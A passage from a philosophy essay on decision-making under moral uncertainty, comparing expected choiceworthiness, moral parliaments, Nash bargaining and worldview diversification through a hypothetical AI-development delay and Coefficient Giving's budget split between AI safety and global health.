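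This problem can arise in two ways for expected choiceworthiness, because the small probability can be a chance of success or a credence in a theory. A theory with a credence of one in a trillion can still determine the choice if its stakes are trillions of times larger than those of the other theories. Baker gives an example in which a moderate theory with 99.999% credence scores the first option at 10 and the second at 5, while a fanatical theory with 0.001% credence scores them at 5 and 1,000,000. The expected scores are about 10 and 15, so the rule recommends the second option, even though the person is almost certain that it is worse.

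Giving up expected value wouldn't remove the difficulty. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to swap it for a 0.999 probability of ten happy years, then for a 0.999² probability of a hundred, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living past tonight.

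Anyone who thinks the last ticket is worse than the first can say that at some point a slightly higher chance of the smaller prize is at least as good as a slightly lower chance of a larger one, however large. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. Alternatively, they can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. Beckstead and Thomas call accepting the last ticket recklessness, which is nearly the same as what Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* calls fanaticism.

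### Testing the remedies on the delay

MacAskill and colleagues point out that fanaticism is already a problem when only the facts are uncertain, and they expect the best solution to that problem to work for moral uncertainty too. Baker doubts that the solutions carry over so easily.

One solution is to put a limit on value. Baker objects that we can't simply declare every moral theory to be bounded. On the total view, for instance, another happy life adds just as much however many people already exist. We could instead cap each theory's influence when we combine them, by converting a gain or loss of x lives into a score of

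U(x) = B × tanh(x / B)

which is close to x when x is small and never exceeds B. If B is a billion lives, the 50 trillion expected lives count as a billion and the loss of 21 million hardly changes. The delay then wins if credence in the total view is above about 2%. If B is 100 million, it needs 17%. Neither moral view gives any reason to set B at one figure rather than the other.

The cap also hides differences between policies. If B is a billion, a policy that saves 50 trillion expected lives and one that saves 500 billion get practically the same score on the total view, so a small benefit to people alive today could decide between them.

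Baker adds that someone who is unsure about morality should also be unsure whether to use a cap. If they average over that uncertainty, the uncapped rule is likely to determine their choice, because far more is at stake under it. Beckstead and Thomas argue that, on approaches based on expected utility, people with any credence in recklessness must be reckless. Baker suggests that one could stop the regress by holding that people ought to follow the correct decision theory even if they don't know which it is. But one would then have to explain why the same isn't true of moral theories, which would make a rule for moral uncertainty unnecessary.

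Risk aversion raises the threshold but doesn't remove the problem. If we give a credence t the weight t², the credence needed to justify the delay rises from 0.00004% to about 0.06%. A large enough future would still make that figure as low as we like.

Another approach is to ignore very small credences. This would deal with the mugger, but a cut-off of one in a million would make no difference to someone with 1% credence in the total view. A cut-off of 5% would exclude the total view for that person, but a rise in credence from 4.9% to 5.1% would make 50 trillion expected lives suddenly count, which is an example of timidity. The result would also depend on how we count theories, as it does with My Favourite Theory.

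We might instead ignore only theories that we know to be false, since we seem to know that the mugger is lying. Baker replies that we don't know the total view is false. We also can't rule out every amplified version of a theory, because when we judge one version too extreme, we could easily have made the same judgement about a slightly milder version that isn't too extreme.

Equalising the variance stops the swamping by turning a choice between two options into a vote. But the total view then has the same influence whether the future contains 10¹⁶ lives or 5 billion, even though the delay's net gain would be only 4 million lives in the smaller future.

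MacAskill and colleagues also suggest some theories look fanatical only because of how we match them with other theories. In their example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie, but has a small credence in an absolutist theory that forbids all lying. If we match this theory with utilitarianism on the value of a life, the lie is infinitely bad. If we match them on how bad a lie is, saving lives is infinitely more important on utilitarianism than on absolutism. Doug should lie if he gives utilitarianism, matched the second way, even a hundredth as much credence as absolutism. This doesn't help with the delay, because matching the total and person-affecting views on the well-being of living people has no equally natural alternative.

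The table compares the remedies when the future contains 10¹⁶ lives.

| Method | Credence in the total view needed to favour the delay |
|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | 0.00004% |
| Risk weighting of t² | 0.06% |
| Ignoring credences below 1% | 1% |
| Cap of a billion lives | 2% |
| Cap of 100 million lives | 17% |
| Equal variance, two options | 50% |

Someone with 40% credence in the total view gets the same answer from every method except equal variance, so they don't need to solve the problem of fanaticism before deciding on the delay. The choice of method matters much more to someone whose credence is 1% or 2%.

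### The price of accepting or rejecting fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks we should accept fanaticism because rejecting it is worse. People who reject it have to turn down attractive trades like the devil's. They must also either rank lotteries with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability matter. Their rankings can depend on remote events that no one can affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. And they may decline to rank two lotteries even when they know how they would rank them if they learned more.

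The point about Egypt is easiest to see if value has an upper limit. If the world's total value levels off as more happy people live, then how much another million happy people would add depends on how many have already lived. A government deciding on the delay might then need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

Beckstead and Thomas find serious problems with both timid and reckless theories. Timid theories tend to require extreme aversion to risk, and can still favour some long shots. Reckless theories conflict with very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another, and they rank any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above every guaranteed finite one.

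Baker argues that for someone who accepts the rule and its fanaticism, the most important task would be to look for theories with ever higher stakes, which would take them out of philosophy and into comparative religion and mysticism. They would then have to live by whichever theory with infinite stakes came out ahead. He considers this a strong reason to prefer approaches that aren't fanatical, such as a moral parliament.

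Wilkinson's argument makes it hard to dismiss every low-probability gamble, but it doesn't make Baker's conclusion any easier to believe. Since every option has a serious drawback, it is reasonable to use expected choiceworthiness for credences of a few per cent or more and to distrust it when the answer depends on a credence of one in a million. This policy leaves the threshold vague, and any precise threshold would face the objections to a cut-off.

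### Large stakes on the other side

Greaves and Ord note that a theory can avoid being overpowered only if it favours the risky option by an amount that keeps growing with the future population. They doubt that any plausible theory does, apart from critical-level views. But their list of theories doesn't include suffering-focused views. If suffering grows in proportion to the future population, and outweighs the happiness on such a view, the harm of survival also grows without limit.

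Suppose someone has 98.8% credence in the narrow person-affecting view, 1% in the total view and 0.2% in a suffering-focused view on which survival is ten times as bad as it is good on the total view. With 10¹⁶ future lives, the total view contributes the equivalent of 500 billion lives in favour of the delay, and the suffering-focused view contributes a trillion against it. The rule therefore rejects the delay. It would favour the delay if credence in the suffering-focused view were 0.05%, and few people could say whether their own credence is closer to 0.05% or 0.2%.

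Anyone who uses the rule to argue for the delay based on a 1% credence in the total view must also accept that a 0.2% credence in a suffering-focused view could reverse the conclusion.

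## Moral parliaments and bargaining

A moral parliament limits how much influence a theory can gain from large stakes, because a theory's power depends on how many delegates it has. In a parliament of 1,000, a suffering-focused view with 0.2% credence would have 2 delegates, however high the stakes are according to that view.

### From Bostrom's proposal to proportional-chances voting

In *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*, Bostrom (2009) used a parliament as a metaphor for making decisions under moral uncertainty, which he and Ord thought was roughly right. Each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the decision-maker does what they decide. For example, someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism would live mostly for themselves but might give some of their income to research on existential risks. The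 utilitarian delegates care so much about these risks that they would give up their influence on other issues to get the donation.

Under ordinary majority voting, though, the egoists would win every vote and have no reason to make a deal. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins.

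Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop this further and call the imagined lottery proportional-chances voting. To the delegates, a tenth of the votes seems to carry a one-in-ten chance of winning, so even a large majority has a reason to offer the minority something in exchange for its votes. The votes are then counted in the ordinary way, which removes the risk of drawing an option that almost everyone opposes.

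Newberry and Ord illustrate the method with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a view that counts only human welfare and favours the pie, 30% in one that counts pigs but not clams and favours the linguine, and 10% in one that counts all animals and favours the curry. The other 20% is in a view that forbids pork and permits both other dishes. Her favourite theory recommends the pie, and the linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. But only 10 delegates in 100 strongly object to the clams, so a deal on linguine seems just as plausible. Without exact scores for each dish, a parliament's decision is hard to predict.

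### The delay in a parliament

Suppose a government can choose no delay, a full one-year delay, or a combined policy that delays the most advanced AI for a year while speeding up medical AI. The scores below are invented, and each view's scale runs from its worst option to its best.

| Option | Person-affecting view (60% credence) | Total view (40% credence) |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 100 | 0 |
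| Full delay | 0 | 100 |
| Combined policy | 70 | 80 |

My Favourite Theory picks no delay, and so do the Borda rule and a plurality vote without bargaining.

If every delegate votes for their favourite option, proportional-chances voting gives a 60% chance of no delay and a 40% chance of a full delay. The expected scores are 60 on the person-affecting view and 40 on the total view. The combined policy scores higher on both views, at 70 and 80, so all the delegates vote for it.

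Now suppose the combined policy scores only 55 on the person-affecting view, perhaps because medical AI depends on the systems that the government is holding back. The person-affecting delegates won't all vote for it, because the lottery gives them 60. They might still accept a partial deal in which 20 of them join the 40 total-view delegates in voting for the combined policy. That would give the combined policy a 60% chance and no delay a 40% chance, for an expected score of 73 on the person-affecting view and 48 on the total view. Both scores are higher than they would be without a deal.

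But the votes are actually counted by plurality, so the combined policy wins by 60 votes to 40 and the person-affecting view gets 55. If its delegates had refused the deal, they would have won and got 100. *Polymath-style attack on the parliamentary model*, an early attempt to formalise the idea, warned that specifying what the delegates know creates a dilemma. A majority has no reason to bargain if it knows that the largest bloc wins, but delegates who believe in the lottery can agree to deals that leave them worse off than they expect.

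### Nash bargaining and the choice of fallback

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the imagined debate with a formula based on the mathematician John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. They start from a disagreement point, the outcome if the theories fail to agree. An option's gain on a theory is its score minus that theory's score at the disagreement point. With two theories, the best option is the one with the highest weighted Nash product,

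(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

where u₁ is the option's score on the first theory, d₁ is that theory's score at the disagreement point and p₁ is the credence in it. An option is eligible only if it leaves neither theory worse off than at the disagreement point.

One candidate for the disagreement point gives each theory its lowest available score, which is zero for both theories here. The combined policy's product is then 70^0.6 × 80^0.4, or about 74. Each of the other two options has a product of zero because one theory gains nothing from it, so the combined policy wins.

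If these three policies were the only possible agreements, the combined policy would win even with 99.99% credence in the person-affecting view, since any theory that gained nothing would reduce the product to zero. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this by allowing lotteries between options. With 99% credence in the person-affecting view, the best agreement is then a 97% chance of no delay and a 3% chance of the combined policy. If credence in the person-affecting view is between 20% and 70%, the best agreement is the combined policy without a lottery.

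Another candidate is a lottery that selects each theory's top-ranked option with a probability equal to the credence in that theory. This gives 60 on the person-affecting view and 40 on the total view, the same as voting without a deal. The combined policy still wins, with gains of 10 and 40. If it scored 55 on the person-affecting view, that would be 5 points less than the lottery gives, and the agreement would fail.

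A mixture can again make a deal possible. With a first score of 55, the Nash product is highest at about a 66% chance of the combined policy and a 34% chance of no delay. This mixture scores roughly 70 on the person-affecting view and 52 on the total view, both higher than under the lottery. With the original score of 70, the best mixture is a five-in-six chance of the combined policy and a one-in-six chance of no delay.

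The disagreement point could also be whatever happens if the government does nothing, which usually means no delay. That outcome already scores 100 on the person-affecting view, so its delegates have nothing to gain from an agreement. If the law instead imposed a full delay until the parties agreed to lift it, the total-view delegates could block any change.

| Method | Result if the combined policy's first score is 70 | Result if it is 55 |
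|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | No delay | No delay |
| Proportional-chances voting, then a plurality count | Combined policy | Combined policy, after the partial deal |
| Nash bargaining from zero, no lotteries in the deal | Combined policy | Combined policy |
| Nash bargaining from the credence lottery, no lotteries in the deal | Combined policy | No agreement |
| Nash bargaining from the credence lottery, lotteries allowed | 5/6 combined policy, 1/6 no delay | 66% combined policy, 34% no delay |
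| Nash bargaining from no delay | No delay | No delay |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that theories don't literally bargain, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. The task is to find a disagreement point that gives sensible results. The credence lottery seems the most defensible, because it depends only on the decision-maker's credences and the option each theory ranks highest, and doesn't favour whichever policy is already in force. But under it, a small change in one score can end the agreement, unless the agreement can include lotteries.

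Lotteries are an odd form of compromise, though. Maximising the Nash product is the same as maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithm of each theory's gain, so the method avoids leaving any theory with very little, but only in expectation. If a half-measure scored 50 on both views, the method would be indifferent between adopting it and tossing a coin between no delay and a full delay. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want a compromise would be just as happy with the coin toss, and they count this against the method.

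Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament is better at finding compromises than maximising expected choiceworthiness, which tends to pick one side's favourite. If we take the scores in the example at face value, expected choiceworthiness also picks the combined policy, with an average of 74. But it switches to a full delay if a point on the total view is worth more than 5.25 points on the person-affecting view. When we matched the two views on the well-being of living people, a point on the total view was worth about 194 points on the person-affecting view.

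Their argument also covers compromises that score 45 on both views, which maximizing expected choiceworthiness would not select at any exchange rate. This part is less convincing, because an even lottery between no delay and a full delay has an expected score of 50 on both views. The lottery should therefore be better than the compromise on both views, unless they count gambling itself as bad.

### Trading votes across issues

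Delegates can often do better by settling several issues together. Suppose the government must also decide whether to build refuges against a catastrophe. Out of 100 points, the person-affecting delegates give 90 to avoiding a delay and 10 to saving the cost of the refuges. The total-view delegates give 40 to the delay and 60 to the refuges. If a lottery by credence settles each issue separately, the expected totals are 60 for the person-affecting delegates and 40 for the total-view delegates. If each side instead gives way on the issue it cares about less, the government builds the refuges and doesn't delay, and the totals rise to 90 and 60.

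Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a supplement to its software for simulating moral parliaments, describes several other kinds of deal. One, taken from Ord, is a trade in which two sides stop working against each other. If one person plans to donate to a campaign for gun rights and another to a campaign for gun control, their donations will cancel out. Both would do better to give the money to Oxfam, even if neither ranks it highly.

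Delegates could also lend each other parts of the budget. If safety research has to happen before advanced AI arrives, while malaria nets will be nearly as useful later, the total-view delegates could use more of the budget now and repay it afterwards. They could also bet on how fast AI will advance, giving up money later if progress turns out to be slow. But bets usually require disagreement about the odds, and delegates for theories held by one person would presumably share that person's factual beliefs. Loans are risky for the lender, because the borrower can't repay them after an extinction and a later government might refuse to.

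The benefits of trade depend on treating separate issues as one decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to efforts to reduce extinction risk. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism, on which the donation matters much more, and common-sense morality, on which the killing matters much more. If she applies Nash bargaining to each choice separately, she should toss a coin for each, and the expected score is 0 on both theories. If she applies it to both choices together, she should let the two die and fund the efforts to reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 on both.

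They regard this dependence as a serious problem. Nobody can settle every decision of a lifetime at once, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids this problem if the theories treat the issues as independent, because the best choice on each issue is then part of the best overall plan.

Newberry and Ord accept that a parliament faces the same dilemma. Separate votes can produce a series of choices that is worse than some other series according to every theory, while a single vote on everything would be too complicated to guide anyone. They suggest using common sense about when to convene the parliament. That may be enough for one person, but in a government, whoever sets the agenda could decide which trades are possible.

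How we divide theories matters less. If we split one theory into two identical copies and divide its credence between them, the Nash product stays the same. Newberry and Ord's delegates vote as individuals, so grouping them into parties makes no difference. But small differences between theories can matter. Suppose we move 1 percentage point of credence from the total view's 40% to a theory that scores no delay at 100 and both other options at 0. If we bargain from zero and don't allow lotteries, every policy now has a product of zero, because each scores zero under at least one theory. If we allow lotteries, no delay gets about a 6% chance.

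### Results from Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool

Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool lets users choose worldviews, give them delegates and see how different methods would divide a charitable budget. A worldview is a set of weights on who matters, when they live, whether preventing harm matters more than creating benefits, what makes a life or an outcome good, and how much risk to accept. The tool's Kantian worldview, for example, gives full weight to humans and none to other animals.

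The tool has 19 hypothetical projects. Each has a scale, which is how much good it would probably do if it succeeded and the user valued all its effects, and probabilities of failing, backfiring or doing exceptionally well. The tool scores the projects by combining this information with the weights in each worldview, and then applies a method such as My Favourite Theory, expected choiceworthiness, approval voting or Nash bargaining.

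Rethink Priorities used the tool to model effective altruists, people who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. The model draws on a 2019 survey in which 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism. It gives two thirds of the seats to utilitarians, a quarter of whom care only about reducing suffering. The parliament then divided money among nine projects on global health and justice, animal welfare and global catastrophes, including one on AI.

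| Method | Where the money goes |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Mainly projects on global catastrophes |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | A broad mixture, with little for standard global health projects |
| Nash bargaining | The widest spread, along with a method that lets each worldview spend its own share |

The AI project can therefore get a large share of the money or none, depending on the method, even with the same credences and the same estimates of what it would achieve. This is partly due to the tool's design, in which ranked-choice voting always gives the whole budget to one project. The other methods spread the money partly because the tool assumes diminishing returns, although Rethink Priorities reports that the general pattern holds without that assumption.

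In the tool's version of approval voting, a delegate normally approves an allocation if it gives their worldview at least 80% of the best score available. Under that rule, the person-affecting delegates would reject the combined policy, which scores 70 for them, and the no-delay policy would win by 60 approvals to 40. With a threshold of 65%, all the delegates would approve the combined policy and it would win. The threshold therefore matters as much as the disagreement point does in Nash bargaining.

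The results also depend on factual estimates, such as a project's scale. The Cassandra Fund, an imaginary project that raises public awareness of existential threats to get safety laws passed, does poorly under several methods when every worldview has equal representation. If its scale is ten times larger, expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining favour it, but approval voting still doesn't. The larger scale makes no difference to person-affecting delegates if it comes from more future people.

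In the tool's Nash bargaining, the disagreement point gives each worldview a share of the budget to spend, equal to its credence. This split is more relevant to grants than to a yes-or-no choice about a delay. Bargaining rarely improves on it. As a rule of thumb, Rethink Priorities expects a compromise only when each side considers a project at least half as good as its favourite. That is hard to meet when one side mainly cares about animals and the other about future people.

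In the discussion with Clatterbuck and colleagues, one team member said that the choice between the methods depends on what kind of community people want to be. That makes sense for a group, whose members may want a say even when they lose, but it is less helpful to someone deciding alone, who has no other members to satisfy.

### Threats and false scores

If the disagreement point depends on what delegates say they would do, they can gain by making threats. Suppose the combined policy scores 55 on the person-affecting view, so its delegates prefer the credence lottery. The total-view delegates then announce that if they win the lottery, they will choose a harsher delay that also withdraws medical AI tools already in use. This delay scores 90 on their own view and −100 on the person-affecting view. The lottery is now worth 20 to the person-affecting view and 36 to the total view, so the person-affecting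 delegates accept the combined policy. If the threat fails, the lottery is worth only 4 points less to the total-view delegates than it was before.

Rethink Priorities asks whether a parliament should allow extortion and, if not, how to prohibit it formally. One answer is to base the disagreement point on the option each theory actually ranks first, whatever its delegates announce. This is easy when one person is imagining the parliament, but on a committee somebody would have to judge which delegates had stated their first choices sincerely.

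Delegates can also misstate their scores. Suppose the combined policy scores 70 on the person-affecting view, but its delegates report 55. If the deal can include lotteries, misreporting raises the chance of no delay from about 17% to 34% and their true expected score from 75 to 80. Without lotteries, misreporting makes the agreement fail, and they get an expected 60 instead of 70.

MacAskill replies, in a passage that Rethink Priorities quotes, that theories aren't agents and can't hide their rankings, so a person who changed a theory's scores would only be deceiving herself. Newberry and Ord similarly suggest stipulating that the imaginary delegates don't know how to game the vote. Both replies work for a single honest person, but they don't protect a ministry or foundation where officials who hold the different views supply the scores themselves.

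### Whether bargaining avoids comparing theories

Bargaining is attractive partly because it seems to need no common scale. The Nash solution multiplies the gains of different theories, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the result doesn't depend on each theory's units. If we multiply all the total view's scores by 1,000, every option's product rises by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. This counts against Rethink Priorities' suggestion, made in a footnote, that multiplying gains brings back the problem of comparison.

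Bargaining still sets an exchange rate between the views, even though nobody has to state one. In the example that allows lotteries and uses a credence lottery as the fallback, the best agreement gains the person-affecting view 15 points and the total view about 27. Near that agreement, the formula treats a point on the total view as worth about 56% of a point on the person-affecting view, before weighting by credence. This rate depends on the options and the fallback. It would be the same if the future contained a million times as many people, as long as the total view's scores still ran from 0 to 100 in the same proportions.

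Bargaining therefore replaces a comparison of stakes with a rule for sharing influence, much as equalising the variance does, and it is just as hard to justify when two views appear to share a unit.

The rule also doesn't remove fanaticism completely. Suppose someone has 99% credence in the person-affecting view and 1% in the total view, and the only options are no delay and a full delay, scored as before. If failing to agree would score −10,000 on the person-affecting view and 0 on the total view, a full delay has the highest Nash product. Disagreement is so bad on the person-affecting view that even 99% credence in that view doesn't prevent this result. This can't happen if the fallback is a credence lottery, because Nash bargaining between two opposed options then returns the lottery.

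In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, one that equalises the spread of each theory's scores. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), instead calls it an open question which of the two is better.

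## Splitting a budget among moral views

Bargaining is one way to give every moral view some influence over a decision. When the decision is about money, a simpler way is to give each view a share of the budget and spend that share on what is best according to that view. Karnofsky (2016) called this approach "worldview diversification" and explained why Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he co-founded, had adopted it.

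A worldview in his sense is a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. It mixes moral views with views about facts and methods. Someone might prefer bed nets to AI safety because they don't count future people, think the risk from AI is small, or distrust speculative estimates.

### Karnofsky's reasons for splitting

Karnofsky starts with the case against splitting. He estimated that one cent spent on campaigns against cages did a hen as much good as an extra year of life, while GiveWell's best charity needed about $100 to save a year of human life. Per dollar, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good if a hen's year counts as much as a person's, and none if hens don't matter. Even a 1% chance that hens matter that much would give the campaigns a hundred times as much expected good per dollar. He rejects risk aversion as a reason to split, because a foundation doesn't go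 bankrupt if it achieves nothing.

Karnofsky's first reply is that returns diminish. In causes such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, he guessed that ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the others. Spending everything on the best does 10 units, while an even split does 14. The even split does less good if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others, and Karnofsky accepts that his argument fails when one worldview is much better than the others.

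He also argues from fairness that if people with different values negotiated before they knew who would be rich, they might agree that whoever ended up with the money would fund the others' main causes until returns fell. If returns diminish as he guesses, a rich person who spent only a tenth of their fortune on their own cause would still do half as much good there as by spending all of it.

The other reasons for splitting a budget are practical. A foundation with staff in several fields can move quickly if it changes its mind, and can advise donors with different values. It can also learn from work with visible results, which efforts to prevent extinction rarely produce.

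Open Philanthropy revised the approach in 2018. It planned to divide its capital into "buckets" for a long-termist worldview, a near-termist one concerned only with humans, and a near-termist one that includes animals. Each bucket's size would depend on the credence in its worldview, how much was at stake according to it, and possible deals between worldviews. Open Philanthropy expected to give at least half of its capital to long-termist work and about 10% to "straightforward charity", such as GiveWell's recommendations. Karnofsky wanted that 10% partly as a costly signal of good values, because a version of himself who knew less about AI risk would distrust a funder that spent nothing on simply helping the poor.

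### What Coefficient Giving spends now

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025 and directed over $1 billion that year (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now lists four worldviews, which focus on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and animals. The organisation generally divides its budget among them according to how credible it finds each one, and accepts that it will therefore fail to maximise its impact by any single standard.

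In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving reports committing $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. One grant, to a new alignment organisation, Resolution, was for $160 million. Coefficient Giving's funding for farm animal welfare is also growing significantly, though the announcement gives no figure.

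Funding for global health has grown too. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, which it describes as a one-off surge (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). It expects other donors to give much more in the coming years, and wants to fill gaps now and help charities grow in time to use that money. It also thinks that AI, if people manage it safely, could make the world so much richer that less aid would be needed later.

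These increases reflect changes in timing and expected funding, so they are weak evidence of the organisation's moral credences. The two causes may not compete much in the short run, because staff time is the main limit on its catastrophic-risk work and GiveWell's recommendations need little of it. Outsiders can't easily work out the full split because, according to a reply under *Eric Dalva's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Coefficient Giving no longer publishes an overview of all its grants. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that global health has received the largest share of giving so far by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple who provide most of the money. This is consistent with the 2018 plan, which covered capital they had yet to give away.

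### Three ways to spend $100 million

Suppose a foundation has $100 million, 60% credence in the narrow person-affecting view and 40% in the total view. It can fund health charities that save a life for $5,000, which is within the range of GiveWell's estimates, or AI safety work as cost-effective as the $100 billion programme. Each $1 million given to the charities saves 200 lives. Each $1 million spent on AI safety cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million, which prevents 82 expected deaths among people alive today and adds 8,200 expected future lives.

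Opportunities also vary from year to year. Suppose the foundation must spend $50 million in each of two years. In the first year, the charities save 250 lives per $1 million and AI safety work is half as effective as usual. In the second, the charities save 150 and AI safety work is 1.5 times as effective as usual.

Splitting the budget by credence gives the charities $30 million and AI safety $20 million each year. If trades between the views are allowed, the total view's $20 million can be lent to the person-affecting view in the first year and the same amount returned in the second.

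| Method | Charities (year 1, year 2) | AI safety (year 1, year 2) | Deaths prevented among the living | Expected future lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By credence | $30m, $30m | $20m, $20m | 15,280 | 328,000 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | $0, $0 | $50m, $50m | 8,200 | 820,000 |
| By credence, with the loan | $50m, $10m | $0, $40m | 18,920 | 492,000 |

The loan improves the result on both views, although each cause still gets the same amount over the two years. Expected choiceworthiness, with the views matched on the well-being of living people, produces the best result on the total view and the worst on the person-affecting view. It gives the charities nothing because, at the average rates, $1 million spent on AI safety is worth about 3,360 lives. A charity would have to save a life for less than about $300 to compete.

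Equalising the variance over every possible split instead puts all the money into the charities in the first year and into AI safety in the second. This prevents 18,650 deaths among people alive now and adds 615,000 expected future lives, so it also does better than the plain split on both views, without bargaining.

Diminishing returns move the split that maximizes expected choiceworthiness only slightly toward 60–40. If Karnofsky's guess held at every scale, good done would grow with the 0.3 power of spending. The best ratio of spending between two causes would then be R^1.43, where R is how many times as much good one cause does as the other when both get the same amount. If AI safety is 17 times as good as the charities, it should get about $98 million. The charities would have to be about a third better than AI safety to justify getting $60 million.

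The 60–40 split therefore has to be justified by fairness, or by the claim that the views can't be compared on a common scale. Coefficient Giving considers such moral incommensurability the best reason to diversify, though it calls the idea controversial. The idea is more convincing when comparing hens with humans than when comparing these two views, which seem to agree about how bad a living person's death is.

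### When the person-affecting share should fund AI safety

A 60% credence in the person-affecting view doesn't mean 60% of the money should go to health charities. Open Philanthropy noted in 2018 that near-termist, human-centred reasons alone might justify some work on catastrophic risks. It also considered a form of near-termism that counts future people, up to 100 times the number alive today, which in this example would include everyone the total view counts.

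On the narrow view, AI safety work beats a charity that saves a life for $5,000 if $1 million cuts extinction risk by more than about 1 in 41 million, which is 2.4 times the rate assumed here. Coefficient Giving's current standard for health grants is a year of healthy life for $100. If each person would lose 32.5 years to extinction, as Lewis estimated, $1 million must cut the risk by about 1 in 27 million to meet that standard, or 3.75 times the assumed rate. So on this view, none of the $60 million should go to AI safety at the assumed rate.

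But some projects are probably much better than average. Suppose the foundation finds $50 million of AI projects that cut the risk by 1 in 20 million per $1 million, while the rest cut it by only 1 in 100 million. The total view's $40 million would cover all but $10 million of the better projects. Those remaining projects would prevent 410 deaths among the living per $1 million, twice as many as the charities, so the foundation should fund them from the person-affecting share and spend the other $50 million of that share on health. If $100 million of such projects were available, the whole budget should go to AI safety, and the foundation would not need a method of combining the views.

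But if the person-affecting share is spent first, it pays for all $50 million of the good projects, and the total view's $40 million goes to weak ones. The foundation then prevents 25,780 deaths among the living instead of 30,500. The manager of the person-affecting share therefore has a reason to wait for the other manager to pay. To prevent this, the foundation could first choose the projects that both views want and then divide their cost between the two shares.

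Coefficient Giving already spends some of its global health money on AI. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a $10–30 million call for work to ensure that advances in AI improve health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. This work helps living people, but its main aim isn't to prevent extinction.

### Whether fixed shares waste money

The loan in the example illustrates the main objection to fixed shares. Sempere (2023) points out in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that a funder's choices imply an exchange rate between causes. A funder that prefers 10 units of one good to 2 of another, and 3 of the second to 5 of the first, values a unit of the first at between 0.2 and 0.6 units of the second. With fixed yearly shares, this implied rate changes whenever the available grants do, so moving money between causes in different years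 could do more for both.

Trades would fix this, but Sempere dislikes exchange rates that depend on who bargains best. He would rather estimate the relative value of different causes directly and equalise what the last dollar achieves in each. He concedes that such estimates are very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future.

Open Philanthropy's version is more flexible than the one he criticises. If next year's opportunities look better under one moral view, that view's bucket can save money for them without a trading partner. It needs a loan only to spend more than it has. The 2018 plan also described a possible deal in which long-termist buckets would get more money if the risk of civilisational collapse turned out to be above some level, and near-termist buckets would get more if it turned out to be low.

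Another rule is that a huge and unusual gain on one moral view should outweigh a modest and ordinary loss on another. Open Philanthropy imagines dividing $100 million between campaigns for hens and GiveWell's charities, on assumptions that make the campaigns 2,500 times as effective. It then imagines finding a treatment for a rare disease that would do 1,000 times as much good per dollar as the charities. The campaigns are still more than twice as effective as the treatment, but Open Philanthropy sees a strong intuitive case for funding the treatment. This rule lets budget shares change with the available opportunities, but someone still has to judge which gains are large enough to qualify.

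Within global health, Coefficient Giving does what Sempere recommends. It increased its grant to GiveWell partly to bring the two organisations' funding standards closer, because while they differed, it could do more good with the same money by moving some to whichever had the higher standard. It doesn't extend this reasoning across worldviews, since it sees no common scale on which to compare their standards. That is a reasonable defence where no scale exists. A funder splitting its budget between the total and person-affecting views should at least calculate how much good the split gives up according to each.

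### How the number of worldviews affects the shares

If a funder split its budget equally among worldviews, each moral view's share would depend on how the funder grouped the views. With Open Philanthropy's three worldviews, long-termism would get a third of the money. If the funder treated long-termists who give moral weight to animals and those who don't as separate worldviews, the two would together get half. Open Philanthropy merged them because they would fund much the same work.

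Shares based on credence avoid this problem, because dividing the person-affecting view into six versions with 10% credence each still leaves them $60 million in total. Setting a minimum grant for each worldview brings the problem back. If the minimum is $14 million, to cover staff and the search for good projects, the six versions get $84 million and only $16 million is left for the total view. Merging worldviews that recommend the same projects is a sensible remedy, and it also avoids paying six teams to look for them.

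### One donor among many

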